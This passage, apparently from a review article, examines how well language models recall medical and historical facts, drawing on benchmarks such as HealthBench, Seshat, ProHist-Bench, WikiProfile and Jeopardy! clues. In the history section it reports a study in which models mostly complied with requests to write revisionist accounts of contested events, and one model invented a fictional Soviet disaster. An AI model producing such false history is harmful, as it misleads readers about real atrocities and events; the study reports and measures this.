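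Even the accuracy items cover only the facts that the rubric's writers thought of. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one medical error into a copy of each answer, such as a wrong dose, a fictional study or a missed drug interaction, then marked both versions with the same rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

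The most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues score each pair 1 if the original wins, ½ for a tie and 0 if the version with the added error wins, so a rubric unaffected by the errors would average 0.5. HealthBench averaged 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 more pairs in every 100 than it lost. HealthBench Professional scored barely above chance. It has about 2 items per question, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample, so its items are less likely to cover the altered fact.

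Rubrics were best at catching errors that their writers could anticipate, such as telling a patient with an emergency to wait. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which are typical confabulations, were among the errors they caught least often, although the clinical reviewers strongly agreed that these could change treatment.

A model can therefore score high on HealthBench while inventing a fair number of details. The same is true of doctors, since a rubric that doesn't cover a wrong dose will miss it in anyone's answer. HealthBench overstates the models' lead if they make more of these uncovered errors than doctors do, and understates it if they make fewer. Finding out which is the case would require checking every factual statement in both the models' and the doctors' answers.

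According to OpenAI figures reported by The Decoder, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations before its launch and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. That leaves about 28 responses in which the doctors noticed a problem. But the tool could search, so the result doesn't measure recall alone, and readers can easily miss a wrong dose or reference if it looks plausible and they don't look it up.

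### OpenAI as author, grader and contestant

OpenAI wrote HealthBench, supplied the grader and tested its own models on it. A company in this position could unintentionally favour its own models, for example by rewarding the style of answer it trains them to give. GPT-4.1 marked the 2025 answers and was also one of the models that outscored the doctors.

OpenAI's main defence of using GPT-4.1 as a grader is that it marks much as doctors do. OpenAI released 60,896 judgments by doctors on whether answers met specific criteria, and Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed them independently in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and the doctors ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between doctors. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and has a maximum of 1. Because doctors marked 77% of the items as met,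 a grader that approved everything would score about 0.44.

The doctors disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. Little of this came from some doctors marking more strictly than others, since the doctor's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Disagreement was more than twice as likely when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, so clearer questions might reduce it.

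These data show that GPT-4.1 does not grade eccentrically, but they provide little evidence about whether it can spot a false fact. They cover 34 general criteria, such as seeking context, expressing uncertainty and referring emergencies, most of which require judging what is appropriate. Agreement on whether an answer is cautious enough does not establish that the grader would notice a dose of 50 mg in place of 5 mg. The data also do not show that the rubrics cover the right things.

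Other evidence makes deliberate favouritism less likely. The questions are public, and on HealthBench Professional the base GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.1 points. The human panel that preferred GPT-5.5 Instant did not use an AI grader, although OpenAI ran that comparison too.

### General chatbots and clinical tools

Researchers outside OpenAI used HealthBench in a study that Nature Medicine published in June 2026. They tested three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and two specialized tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI), according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. They did not test doctors, so the study has no human baseline.

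The general models outscored the medical tools on all three tests. On HealthBench, EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* lists GPT-5.2 at 88.0%, Gemini at 79.3% and Claude at 77.0%, against 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate. A panel of three AI models marked the answers, so these figures are not comparable with OpenAI's own. The gap was much smaller on US licensing questions, where Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. Some of the HealthBench gap may therefore come from style; for instance, tools that write for doctors could lose points on items that reward plain language.

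Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have been trained on the benchmark answers, which could also bias them as judges. The researchers responded by adding 100 real questions from doctors. Three doctors from a pool of 12 assessed each answer without knowing which tool had written it. The general models again did better. OpenEvidence rejected the study, and AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that the company accused the researchers of bias and serious methodological errors.

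Another set of questions produced the opposite ranking. When 149 practising doctors compared answers to 620 questions that other doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, they preferred OpenEvidence to Gemini 3.1 Pro and to newer versions of GPT and Claude. Its wins exceeded its losses by 25 to 39 percentage points on each of five qualities, including accuracy and completeness. The preference held after adjustment for answer length. The winner seems to depend heavily on whose questions the test uses. Both specialized tools draw on clinical sources when they answer, so neither result measures how much a model can recall unaided.

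### Diagnosing patients

In April 2026 *Science* published a study in which OpenAI's o1 series matched or beat doctors on a range of diagnostic tasks. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), compares the models with hundreds of doctors, most of whom had worked on the same cases in earlier studies. On five cases about how to manage a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 86%, compared with 34% for doctors with conventional resources such as internet search.

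The researchers also gave o1 and two senior doctors the records of 79 emergency patients in Boston. Two other doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing who had written them. At the first stage, when nurses decide how urgent a case is, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the senior doctors. *OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses* (Shah, 2026) gives the published figures as 67% for o1 and roughly 50–55% for the doctors.

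Diagnosis requires more than recall, since the doctor or model must also decide which findings matter and weigh the possibilities. In the emergency results, for example, o1's score rose from 65.8% to 79.7% by the time patients were admitted to hospital. The model's knowledge of diseases stayed the same throughout, and only the information about the patients changed.

Some of the study's other measures have even less to do with recall. On 80 written responses about virtual patients, o1-preview received full marks 78 times and senior doctors 28 times. The marks were for how well the writer set out the clinical reasoning, so a busy doctor who knew why a diagnosis fit but didn't write it all down could have lost marks.

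### When the facts are rare

Models should do worse on facts that few documents mention, and free-text questions about unusual patients can test this. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, built 639 questions from published case reports in which doctors had gone beyond standard guidelines. They kept only reports from after 2022 that few other articles had cited. Each question describes a patient up to the point where the usual options ran out and asks for the next step. An AI model changed details such as the patient's age so that the question no longer matched the report exactly, and doctors checked that the changed question still made medical sense.

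The scoring differs sharply from HealthBench's. Each answer is either right or wrong, and it counts as right only if its main recommendation matches the step in the report. An answer that lists the right step among others without prioritizing it counts as wrong. GPT-5.2 marked the answers, and doctors agreed with 93% of a sample of 100 verdicts.

| Model | From memory | With retrieved reports (best setting) | With the source report |
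|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 74.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6% | 76.7% | 86.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.1% | 64.0% | 78.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 95.5% on Japan's licensing exams, answered fewer than half of these questions correctly from memory. The lack of answer choices explains part of the drop. MedGemma 27B's score fell from 86.1% to 48.5% when exam questions lost their answer choices, and its 37.1% here is only 11 points lower. The questions differ too much to compare the scores exactly, but removing the choices seems to have lowered MedGemma's score more than the rarity of the facts did.

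The columns also help to separate missing facts from other failures. Giving GPT-5.2 the source report raised its score by 34 points, closing about three-quarters of its gap to 100%. Missing knowledge probably accounts for at most those 34 points, since the report also describes what the doctors did next and a model can simply copy it. The other 10 points cannot come from a failure of memory, because the report contained the answer. In more than 40% of the errors made with the report, GPT-5.2 and the other leading general models did not follow the task as set, for example by combining several treatments when the question asked for one step. Some of the errors may not have been medical errors, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a patient can have more than one reasonable next step.

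Lee and colleagues did not give the questions to doctors, so specialists answering from memory might score higher or lower than 56%. Few specialists would try to answer such questions from memory. Doctors told the researchers in interviews that when a patient falls outside the guidelines, they consult colleagues and look for similar published cases.

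## Historical facts: expert databases and contests with quiz players

History has no licensing exam like medicine's, with a pass mark and thousands of past candidates, so researchers have compared models with a scholarly databank, a small group of historians and contestants on a television quiz. In the one study that tested historians without books, the best models outscored them on factual questions. The best models also probably recall more general knowledge than most quiz champions, although the evidence about the human players is limited.

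### A test built from the Seshat databank

In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, published in 2024, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues present a broad test of historical knowledge. It draws on Seshat, a databank that historians, archaeologists and research assistants have been building since 2011. Each entry states whether a past society had a feature, such as writing, during a given period, and includes an explanation and at least one reference. The test uses about 36,000 entries on warfare, religion, law, the economy and other subjects, covering more than 600 societies, mostly from between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE.

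Every question offers the same four answers: present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent. The "inferred" answers apply when direct evidence is missing or sparse but indirect evidence suggests presence or absence. For example, a question might ask which answer fits writing in the Inca Empire between two given dates. Inca officials kept records on knotted cords, but the model has to do more than recall this fact. It also has to decide whether the databank would count the cords as writing and judge how direct the evidence is.

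The researchers ran seven models in August 2024. They told each model to act as a history expert, showed it four worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of the four answer types. They chose it because 47% of the correct answers are "present", so a model that always gave that answer would have an ordinary accuracy of 47% but a balanced accuracy of 25%, the same as random guessing. The table also includes ordinary accuracy, taken from Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page.

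| Model | Balanced accuracy, four answers | Ordinary accuracy, four answers | Balanced accuracy, present or absent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.0% | 53.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 50.9% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.8% | 53.2% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.5% | 52.7% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.0% | 48.0% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 44.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 38.9% | 57.6% |
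| Always answering "present" | 25% | 47% | 50% |

These are poor scores. On ordinary accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 6 points higher than always answering "present" would have, and two of the models scored lower. The fine distinction between direct and indirect evidence doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the best model reached only 63.2% when choosing only between present and absent. Errors in the databank can't explain much either. Experts have reviewed about 14,000 entries, and Hauser and colleagues expect a review of the rest to change fewer than 5%.

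GPT-4 Turbo did far better on school history. Hauser and colleagues cite a score of 95.8% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU, a multi-subject test. A model can therefore answer nearly all of a school exam's world history questions correctly and still do poorly on the details that specialists record.

### Regions and periods

Although trained largely on English text, the models did not score highest on Europe in this test. GPT-4 Turbo scored 44.4% on European societies, below its overall average, and 49.2% on those of Latin America. Its weakest regions were Oceania (38.0%) and sub-Saharan Africa (42.6%). The databank's sources are mostly in English, which may make the regional differences smaller, because a model trained on the main English-language books about the Aztecs, for example, has been trained on much of the material behind the answer key.

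The differences by period are larger and more surprising. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on questions about 8000 to 6000 BCE but only 38.7% on those about 1500 CE onwards, even though fewer documents cover the earlier period. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models cope well with the limited knowledge about early periods but struggle with the complexity of later ones.

Another likely reason is that early questions require less specific knowledge. Anyone who knows roughly when writing and metal weapons first appeared can answer many questions about a village in 7000 BCE without having heard of the village. Balanced accuracy stops a model from gaining by always answering "absent", but a model can still benefit from this kind of inference. By 1700 CE, some societies had a given institution and their neighbours did not, so a model has to know about the particular society. The later score may therefore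 measure recall better. It is also based on about 6,600 questions, compared with 349 for the early period.

All of these figures are out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab lists results only for the original seven models, which are several generations old. Models have improved so much on other tests since 2024 that 46% is a poor guide to what a current model would score.

### What a historian would score

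Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of expert knowledge, but no historian took the test. The study compared the models with the databank, which many specialists and assistants spent more than a decade compiling from over 2,700 references. A perfect score would match what a large team with a library can establish, a much higher standard than one person's memory.

A single historian might score lower than GPT-4 Turbo on the full set of questions. Suppose a historian of Europe knew the answer to every European question and guessed blindly on the others. Europe accounts for 13% of the questions, so the historian's expected score would be about 13% plus a quarter of the remaining 87%, or 35%. That is roughly GPT-3.5 Turbo's score and 11 points below GPT-4 Turbo's. On the European questions alone, the historian would score 100%, compared with 44.4% for GPT-4 Turbo.

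Real historians would forget some facts about their own region, but they could also make educated guesses about other regions, as the models do. A person would score GPT-4 Turbo's 46% by knowing 28% of the answers and guessing blindly on the rest, and it's quite possible that few historians know 28% of the answers across all regions and 10,000 years. Without a human baseline, the test can rank models and reveal gaps in their knowledge, but it can't establish whether they recall more or less than historians. Hauser and colleagues describe a human benchmark as valuable future work.

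Comparisons with people are still rare in this field. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) tests models on open-ended questions from the Polish school-leaving exam in history and compares their scores with the distribution of human candidates' scores. These candidates are school-leavers, not historians.

### Why scores differ so much between tests

The gap between 95.8% on school history and 46% on the Seshat questions is part of a wider pattern. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five tests of models' historical abilities and found that scores fall sharply from contaminated to decontaminated datasets, from Western to global history, and from multiple-choice questions to open answers. Hutchinson concludes that models are good at recognizing patterns but can't yet reason historically.

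The drop in scores on decontaminated data matters most for recall, because it suggests that contamination inflated some of the high scores. The medical tests showed only weak signs of such inflation.

The drop in performance from Western to global history is harder to interpret. *Lost in Historical Time?* cites another benchmark, HiBenchLLM, as confirmation that models do worse on content from outside the English-speaking world, including France. Yet Europe was not the models' best region in the Seshat test. The drop from school history to Seshat may have more to do with the level of the questions than with the regions they cover, since school exams cover famous events while Seshat includes topics such as the legal systems of little-known states.

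The lower score on open answers also has more than one possible explanation. As in the medical exams, the model could have scored lower without choices because it failed to recall the fact, even if it reasoned well. To separate recall from reasoning, researchers would need to keep the same facts and change one feature of the test at a time, but different tests usually differ in several ways at once. Hutchinson submitted the article in November 2025, so its conclusion about "frontier" models also predates all 2026 models.

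### Historians working from memory

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing baseline for one narrow subject, the examinations China used to select its officials for more than 1,300 years. Six historians wrote the questions and answers for its test, ProHist-Bench, from 125 scholarly works and original sources. Some of the 400 questions ask for the meaning of a term, some for facts, and some for comparison and argument. A smaller group asks the model to write an examination essay as a candidate of the time would have.

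The historians also wrote a marking checklist for each question, with 27 items on average. One question is what a *zhujuan* was. It was a copy of a candidate's exam paper, which copyists wrote in red ink after clerks had sealed the original to hide the name. An answer earns 3 points for mentioning the red ink, 3 for explaining that the aim was to prevent favouritism, and further points for other details. It loses 5 points for a fabricated source or for misunderstanding a central concept, and 3 for converting a Chinese date wrongly.

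Gao and colleagues compared 18 models and model settings with about 20 history professors and doctoral students, who answered questions under two conditions, from memory and with reference works. The table shows selected results, scored out of 100.

| Who answered | Terms | Facts | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historians with reference works | 74.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 | 34.2 |
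| Qwen3 235B | 31.2 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.0 | 36.6 | 24.2 | 31.3 |
| Historians from memory | 35.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.4 | 15.5 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4 | 21.9 | 16.2 | 14.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro beat the unaided historians by almost 18 points on factual questions, roughly tied with them on terms and scored slightly lower on reasoning, as one would expect if its advantage lay in recall. However, Qwen3 235B did slightly better than the historians on reasoning too, and most of the models averaged lower than the historians. Chinese developers made most of the models that did well, which Gao and colleagues attribute to training on more Chinese text.

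Answers lose marks mainly by leaving out items on the checklist, and few people could list 26 details about how Qing officials searched candidates for hidden notes. A low score, whether a historian's or a model's, therefore doesn't mean that most of the answer was false, and the scores don't measure how often models confabulate. But Gao and colleagues did find that models often gave a correct general definition, then omitted or made up the specifics, such as the names of punishments or the dates when official titles changed.

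Long, thorough answers score higher on checklists of this kind, as they do on HealthBench's. In a separate comparison of prompts, Gao and colleagues told the models to consider what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average on the term, fact and reasoning questions rose from 13.0 under the standard prompt to 26.0. The model's knowledge of history was the same under both prompts, so about half of its second score came from being told what to include. The historians may also have lost marks for leaving things out if they wrote briefly.

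Gao and colleagues do not state how many questions the historians answered or how many historians specialized in the examinations. DeepSeek-R1, one of the contestants, also marked the answers. Its marks correlated with those of human historians at 0.77, which is good but leaves room for error when two scores are only a few points apart. Gemini's 18-point lead on facts is probably too large to come from marking errors alone, but its 5-point lead on the average is much less secure.

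Reference works made a bigger difference than any of this, more than doubling the historians' scores on terms and facts and raising them well above the best model's. Historians normally work with their sources in front of them, so a model that outscores them from memory may not do so under their usual working conditions.

The models did best on major dynasties such as the Tang, Song and Ming, and much worse on the Liao and Jin, for which fewer records survive. The details of a Jin dynasty exam, for example, are hard to work out from general knowledge. Unlike the results by period on the Seshat test, this pattern fits the rule that models are weakest on facts that few documents mention.

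### When a false account isn't a failure of memory

A model can give a false account of a historical event even when it can recall the facts. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, mostly from the 20th and 21st centuries. The dataset pairs a factual account of each event with a revisionist one that a government or political movement has promoted. The researchers asked five medium-sized models about the events in 11 formats, including a plain question, a textbook chapter and a social media post. Three other models then voted on whether each response was closer to the factual account.

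With neutral requests, the share of responses that failed this test ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral 7B. When the request asked for the revisionist version, the range was 80.7% to 96.9%. GPT-4.1 mini's failure rate rose from 11.5% to 80.7%. Its stored knowledge was the same in both conditions, so the increase measures its compliance with the request.

Even the rates for neutral requests combine several kinds of failure. A response can fail because it denies an atrocity, but also because it uses a euphemism, leaves out the worst facts or treats both accounts as equally valid. These are often questions of emphasis and judgment, and the judges disagreed. Depending on the judge, between 8.3% and 28.2% of GPT-4.1 mini's responses to neutral requests failed. The researchers also compiled the accounts without professional historians, and 84% of the events come from seven countries.

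One of their examples, however, is a clear confabulation. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals, and the Soviet authorities hid the disaster. The researchers asked a model to write a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union that year. Their request did not name Kyshtym or push the model towards a revisionist account. The model invented a dam burst on the "Nyadverka River" on 24 August 1957 that killed hundreds of people, instead of describing the real event.

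Recall should also be kept separate from work with supplied documents. Historians have praised models for tasks such as interpreting old texts, and critics have sometimes replied by citing poor scores on tests of stored knowledge. Willison (2025), commenting on one such article, pointed out that all of its examples involved giving the original documents to the model. How well a model does at one of these tasks is not evidence of how well it does at the other.

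Giving models documents doesn't always help. Gao and colleagues gave them passages from Chinese Wikipedia, which lacks much of the detail in their test. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 26.5 with the passages, compared with 32.9 when the researchers only told it to act as a senior historian. The historians' large gain from reference works presumably depended on having the right books and knowing how to use them.

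### Quiz players and *Jeopardy!*

Quiz players offer a tougher comparison for unaided recall, because they train to produce facts from memory within seconds. On *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz, three contestants race to buzz in and answer clues read by the host. In 2011 IBM's computer system Watson defeated two of the show's most successful champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Watson drew its answers from a stored collection of about a billion documents, so this was not closed-book recall in the sense used here.

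Current language models can play without such a collection. Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, gave 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of the show to Qwen2.5-14B, a model that fits in a 9-gigabyte file and runs on a single graphics card. It answered 67.0% correctly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, correctly answered 96% of 300 randomly chosen clues and 95% of another 300 from 2025. With 300 clues, a score of 95% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 92% to 97%.

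The clues cover general knowledge, from science to wordplay, and Noever and McKee give no separate score for history. The nearest category is clues about dates and years. In a balanced sample of 1,384 clues, Qwen2.5-14B got 77% of the date and year clues right, compared with 87% for science and 53% for wordplay. The overall score probably understates how many of the relevant facts the model holds, because wordplay depends more on letters and sounds than on facts, and because the scoring for the full set accepts only responses that closely match the official wording.

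Clues that were harder for people were only slightly harder for the model. The show gives harder clues higher dollar values, and Qwen's accuracy fell from 71% on easy clues to 64% on hard ones. Noever and McKee think high-value clues are hard for people largely because of their convoluted phrasing, which models now handle easily. Another reason may be that a fact unfamiliar to most viewers, such as the capital of a small country, can still appear in thousands of documents.

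Model size also mattered less than in the medical exams. Among five small models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.9%, while the larger Phi-3 14B scored 58.2%. Noever and McKee attribute the gap to Phi-3's training data, which favoured reasoning and code over trivia.

### How champions compare

No one has tested champions on all the clues that Opus 4.8 answered. The available records come from real games, where players choose when to buzz and another player often buzzes first. A champion's accuracy on the clues they answered therefore overstates their recall, while the share of all clues they answered understates it.

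A Jeopardy! player's accuracy can be much higher than the share of possible correct responses the player gives. According to The Jeopardy! Fan's *J!6 Clue Archive* (2026), Matthew Riggle, a champion in 2026, had given 47 correct responses and 6 incorrect ones, an accuracy of 89%. However, he was first on the buzzer for only 47 of 114 clues. J! Archive's *Help* page defines a player's "batting average" as correct responses divided by all the correct responses the player could have given, which works out to about 40% for Riggle's two games.

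If Riggle had to respond to every clue, his accuracy would presumably lie between these two figures. It would be at least 40%, since he answered that share correctly, and probably below 89%, because players tend to stay silent when they don't know the answer. Opus 4.8 had to respond to every clue and got about 95% right. This suggests that it recalls more than Riggle does, but the result can't be extended confidently to Jennings or Rutter, who were far more successful than an ordinary champion.

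Watson's figures show the same effect of selection. Its answers were correct for 75.4% of all the contest clues, but for 94.1% of those on which it was confident enough to respond. If the two human champions could choose their clues as well as Watson did, they would also be much more accurate on the clues they buzzed for than on all the clues.

The last clue of each game, Final Jeopardy!, allows a fairer comparison because there is no buzzer and every contestant still in the game writes a response. J! Archive's *Final Jeopardy! Round statistics for Season 41* lists 10 correct responses out of 24 in eight games, or 42%. Qwen2.5-14B scored 48% on Final Jeopardy! clues across all seasons, so even a small model seems to do about as well as the contestants. But with only 24 responses, the contestants' true rate could be from about 25% to 61%. Only one of a game's 61 clues is the final, so the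 300 clues that Opus 4.8 answered probably included about five finals, too few for a useful score.

### Were the later clues new to the model?

Noever and McKee treat the result on the 2025 clues as their decisive evidence. They argue that a model can't have memorized clues written after it was trained, so its score must reflect knowledge it can apply to new questions. This argument works for Qwen2.5-14B, whose training data ended before 2025. It scored 65% on 8,950 later clues, only two points below its score on the full set. Its accuracy was also roughly flat from the late 1990s onwards, whereas heavy memorization should have favoured the older clues, which have been online longest.

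But the argument fails for Opus 4.8. Noever and McKee based the cutoff on Qwen's training data and used the same period for Claude. According to Anthropic's page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Opus 4.8 was trained on data up to January 2026. The clue collection ends in 2025, so every clue aired before then. Fans post the show's clues online, so Opus 4.8 may have seen many of the "new" clues along with their answers. Its nearly identical scores of 96% and 95% therefore provide no evidence about contamination.

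Opus 4.8 may not have relied on memorized clues, since Qwen did almost as well without having seen them, and a stronger model should need them even less. The 95% may well be close to what Opus 4.8 would score on unseen clues, but it was measured on clues that the model could have seen.

A clue that is new to the model is usually about an old fact. A clue from 2025 might be about which peace ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, and the answer appears in many older texts. Noever and McKee describe success on such clues as answering beyond the material that the model absorbed, but this overstates it, because the model had already absorbed the fact in other wording.

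A test of recall should use newly worded questions about old facts, so that a model can't succeed by remembering the question but has had a chance to learn the answer. Clues that aired from February 2026 onwards would provide such a test for Opus 4.8. Quiz champions could answer the same clues in writing, with no buzzer and no option to pass, so that their recall could be compared with the model's.

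## Why a model that holds a fact can still get it wrong

A wrong answer on an exam or quiz doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but couldn't produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for the two failures separately, using facts from Wikipedia. The best models had stored nearly all of the facts but often failed to produce them when asked a plain question. When a fact never reached the model, it tends to invent an answer, and a line of theory that began in 2023 explains why.

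### Testing storage and recall separately

The test, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Every fact links two things, one of which appears before the other in a Wikipedia passage. An example is that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the passage names Oasis first, the direct question asks where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

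Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model receives the opening of the Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words, which breaks off just before the answer (in this example, the name of the club). The model has to continue the text, a task that closely resembles the next-word prediction of pre-training. The other question gives the same passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a direct question, because a chatbot may continue a passage sensibly without ever stating the fact.

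Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse. In each pair, one is worded like Wikipedia and the other like an everyday question. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times in each of two modes, giving about 4.5 million responses. In one mode the model answered immediately, and in the other, which Calderon and colleagues call "thinking", it could first write out intermediate steps. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It "encodes" a fact if it passes at least one of the two storage questions, and "knows" the fact only if it passes all four recall questions. Models always answer the storage questions without thinking, so that they can't work out the answer from other facts.

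### Stored but not produced

The table shows results for six of the models, as percentages of all the facts. The last three columns divide up the encoded facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled at once | Recalled only with thinking | Not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
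| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall 25–33% of all the facts despite having encoded them, according to Calderon and colleagues' introduction (their results section gives 26–34%). Thinking recovers 40 to 65% of these failures in the models trained to use it. For GPT-5, such failures make up 33.7% of all the facts, and thinking recovers 21.5 percentage points of that, or 64% of the failures.

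The failure rate depends heavily on the strict definition of knowing a fact. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it succeeds once, but as knowing it only if it passes all four recall questions. GPT-5 passes all four on about 65% of the facts it encodes, but it passes both direct questions, which follow the order of the passage, on 82.9%. So about half of its recall failures are on facts that it can produce when asked directly, and an exam with only direct questions would miss these failures.

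Larger models store far more facts. The share of facts that a model had not encoded and could not infer fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 23% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude that size doesn't necessarily improve access to stored facts, because the share of facts encoded but not recalled did not fall. But in their data, the share of encoded facts that a model recalled immediately rose from 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest, so access also improved a great deal by that measure.

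### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are most common for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of only 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, a gap of 21 points. The encoding gap was much larger in small models such as Gemma 3 4B.

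A leading model has usually stored a rare Wikipedia fact, but it needs more help to produce it than it would for a popular one. This complicates the usual explanation for errors on rare facts, that the model lacks room for them or saw too little of them in training. The model probably needs the extra help because a rare fact may appear in only one passage, and a bare question contains little of that passage. A popular fact appears in many contexts, so a question about it has a good chance of resembling one of them. The exact wording seems to matter less, since 104 comparisons between questions worded like Wikipedia and everyday versions showed no significant difference.

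A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question about B whose answer is A, a problem researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-5 passed the direct questions on 82.9% of its encoded facts and the reverse questions on 74%. When the questions came with answer choices, however, the reverse ones were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

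From this, Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the link in both directions and that only recall fails, but the multiple-choice result doesn't prove it. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from Oasis and check whether its first gig was at the Boardwalk, which is the order it learned. It may therefore answer correctly without any usable link from the club to the band. Either way, a model can recognize many answers that it can't produce, which may partly explain why medical exam scores fall when researchers remove the answer choices.

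Reversal could also matter in medicine because a textbook entry usually starts with a disease and lists its symptoms, while a diagnosis starts with the symptoms. But models also train on case reports, which start with the symptoms too, and WikiProfile doesn't include medical questions of this kind.

### Why thinking helps

Surprisingly, thinking helps even though the questions require a single fact and no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations.

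Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. If so, a model would rarely give the right answer consistently. Models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, became more consistent with thinking. The Gemma 3 models with at least 4 billion parameters became less consistent when the researchers merely instructed them to reason step by step, so greater variety may be the right explanation for those models.

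Thinking seems to help models recall stored facts more than it helps them infer answers from other facts. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall at once, and fewer than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. That gap should be smaller if the models were mainly inferring answers, for example by reasoning that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club where new bands played.

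The researchers therefore favour a third explanation, that the intermediate text gives the model context that helps it produce the stored fact. They compare this to someone recalling a name on the tip of their tongue by thinking about where they heard it. The evidence isn't conclusive, as they acknowledge, because a model that lacks one fact about a subject probably also lacks the related facts it would need for an inference.

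Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11. For GPT-5, it cut the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. A model could also narrow this gap by listing possible answers and checking each one against the question, so the gain on reverse questions may not come entirely from better recall.

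### What "encoded" can and can't mean

WikiProfile defines whether a model has stored a fact by how the model behaves, without examining its parameters. It can therefore test commercial models whose parameters are secret, but the 100-word passage in a prompt can contain clues. In one example, the passage names three founders of the Scottish band Love and Money and stops before the bassist's name. A model that only loosely remembers Glasgow musicians might produce the name with that much help.

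Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, and the smallest Gemma encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. But a stronger model can make better use of clues, so the figure of 95 to 98% is most safely read as the share of facts a model can produce with strong hints. The figure hardly depends on the pass mark, since the leading models still stored nearly all the facts when the researchers required more than 99% of the answers to be right.

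Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and marked the answers, which could have favoured Google's models. In a check on 4,160 responses, a grader based on GPT-5 gave the same mark 98.2% of the time, so bias in the marking is probably small.

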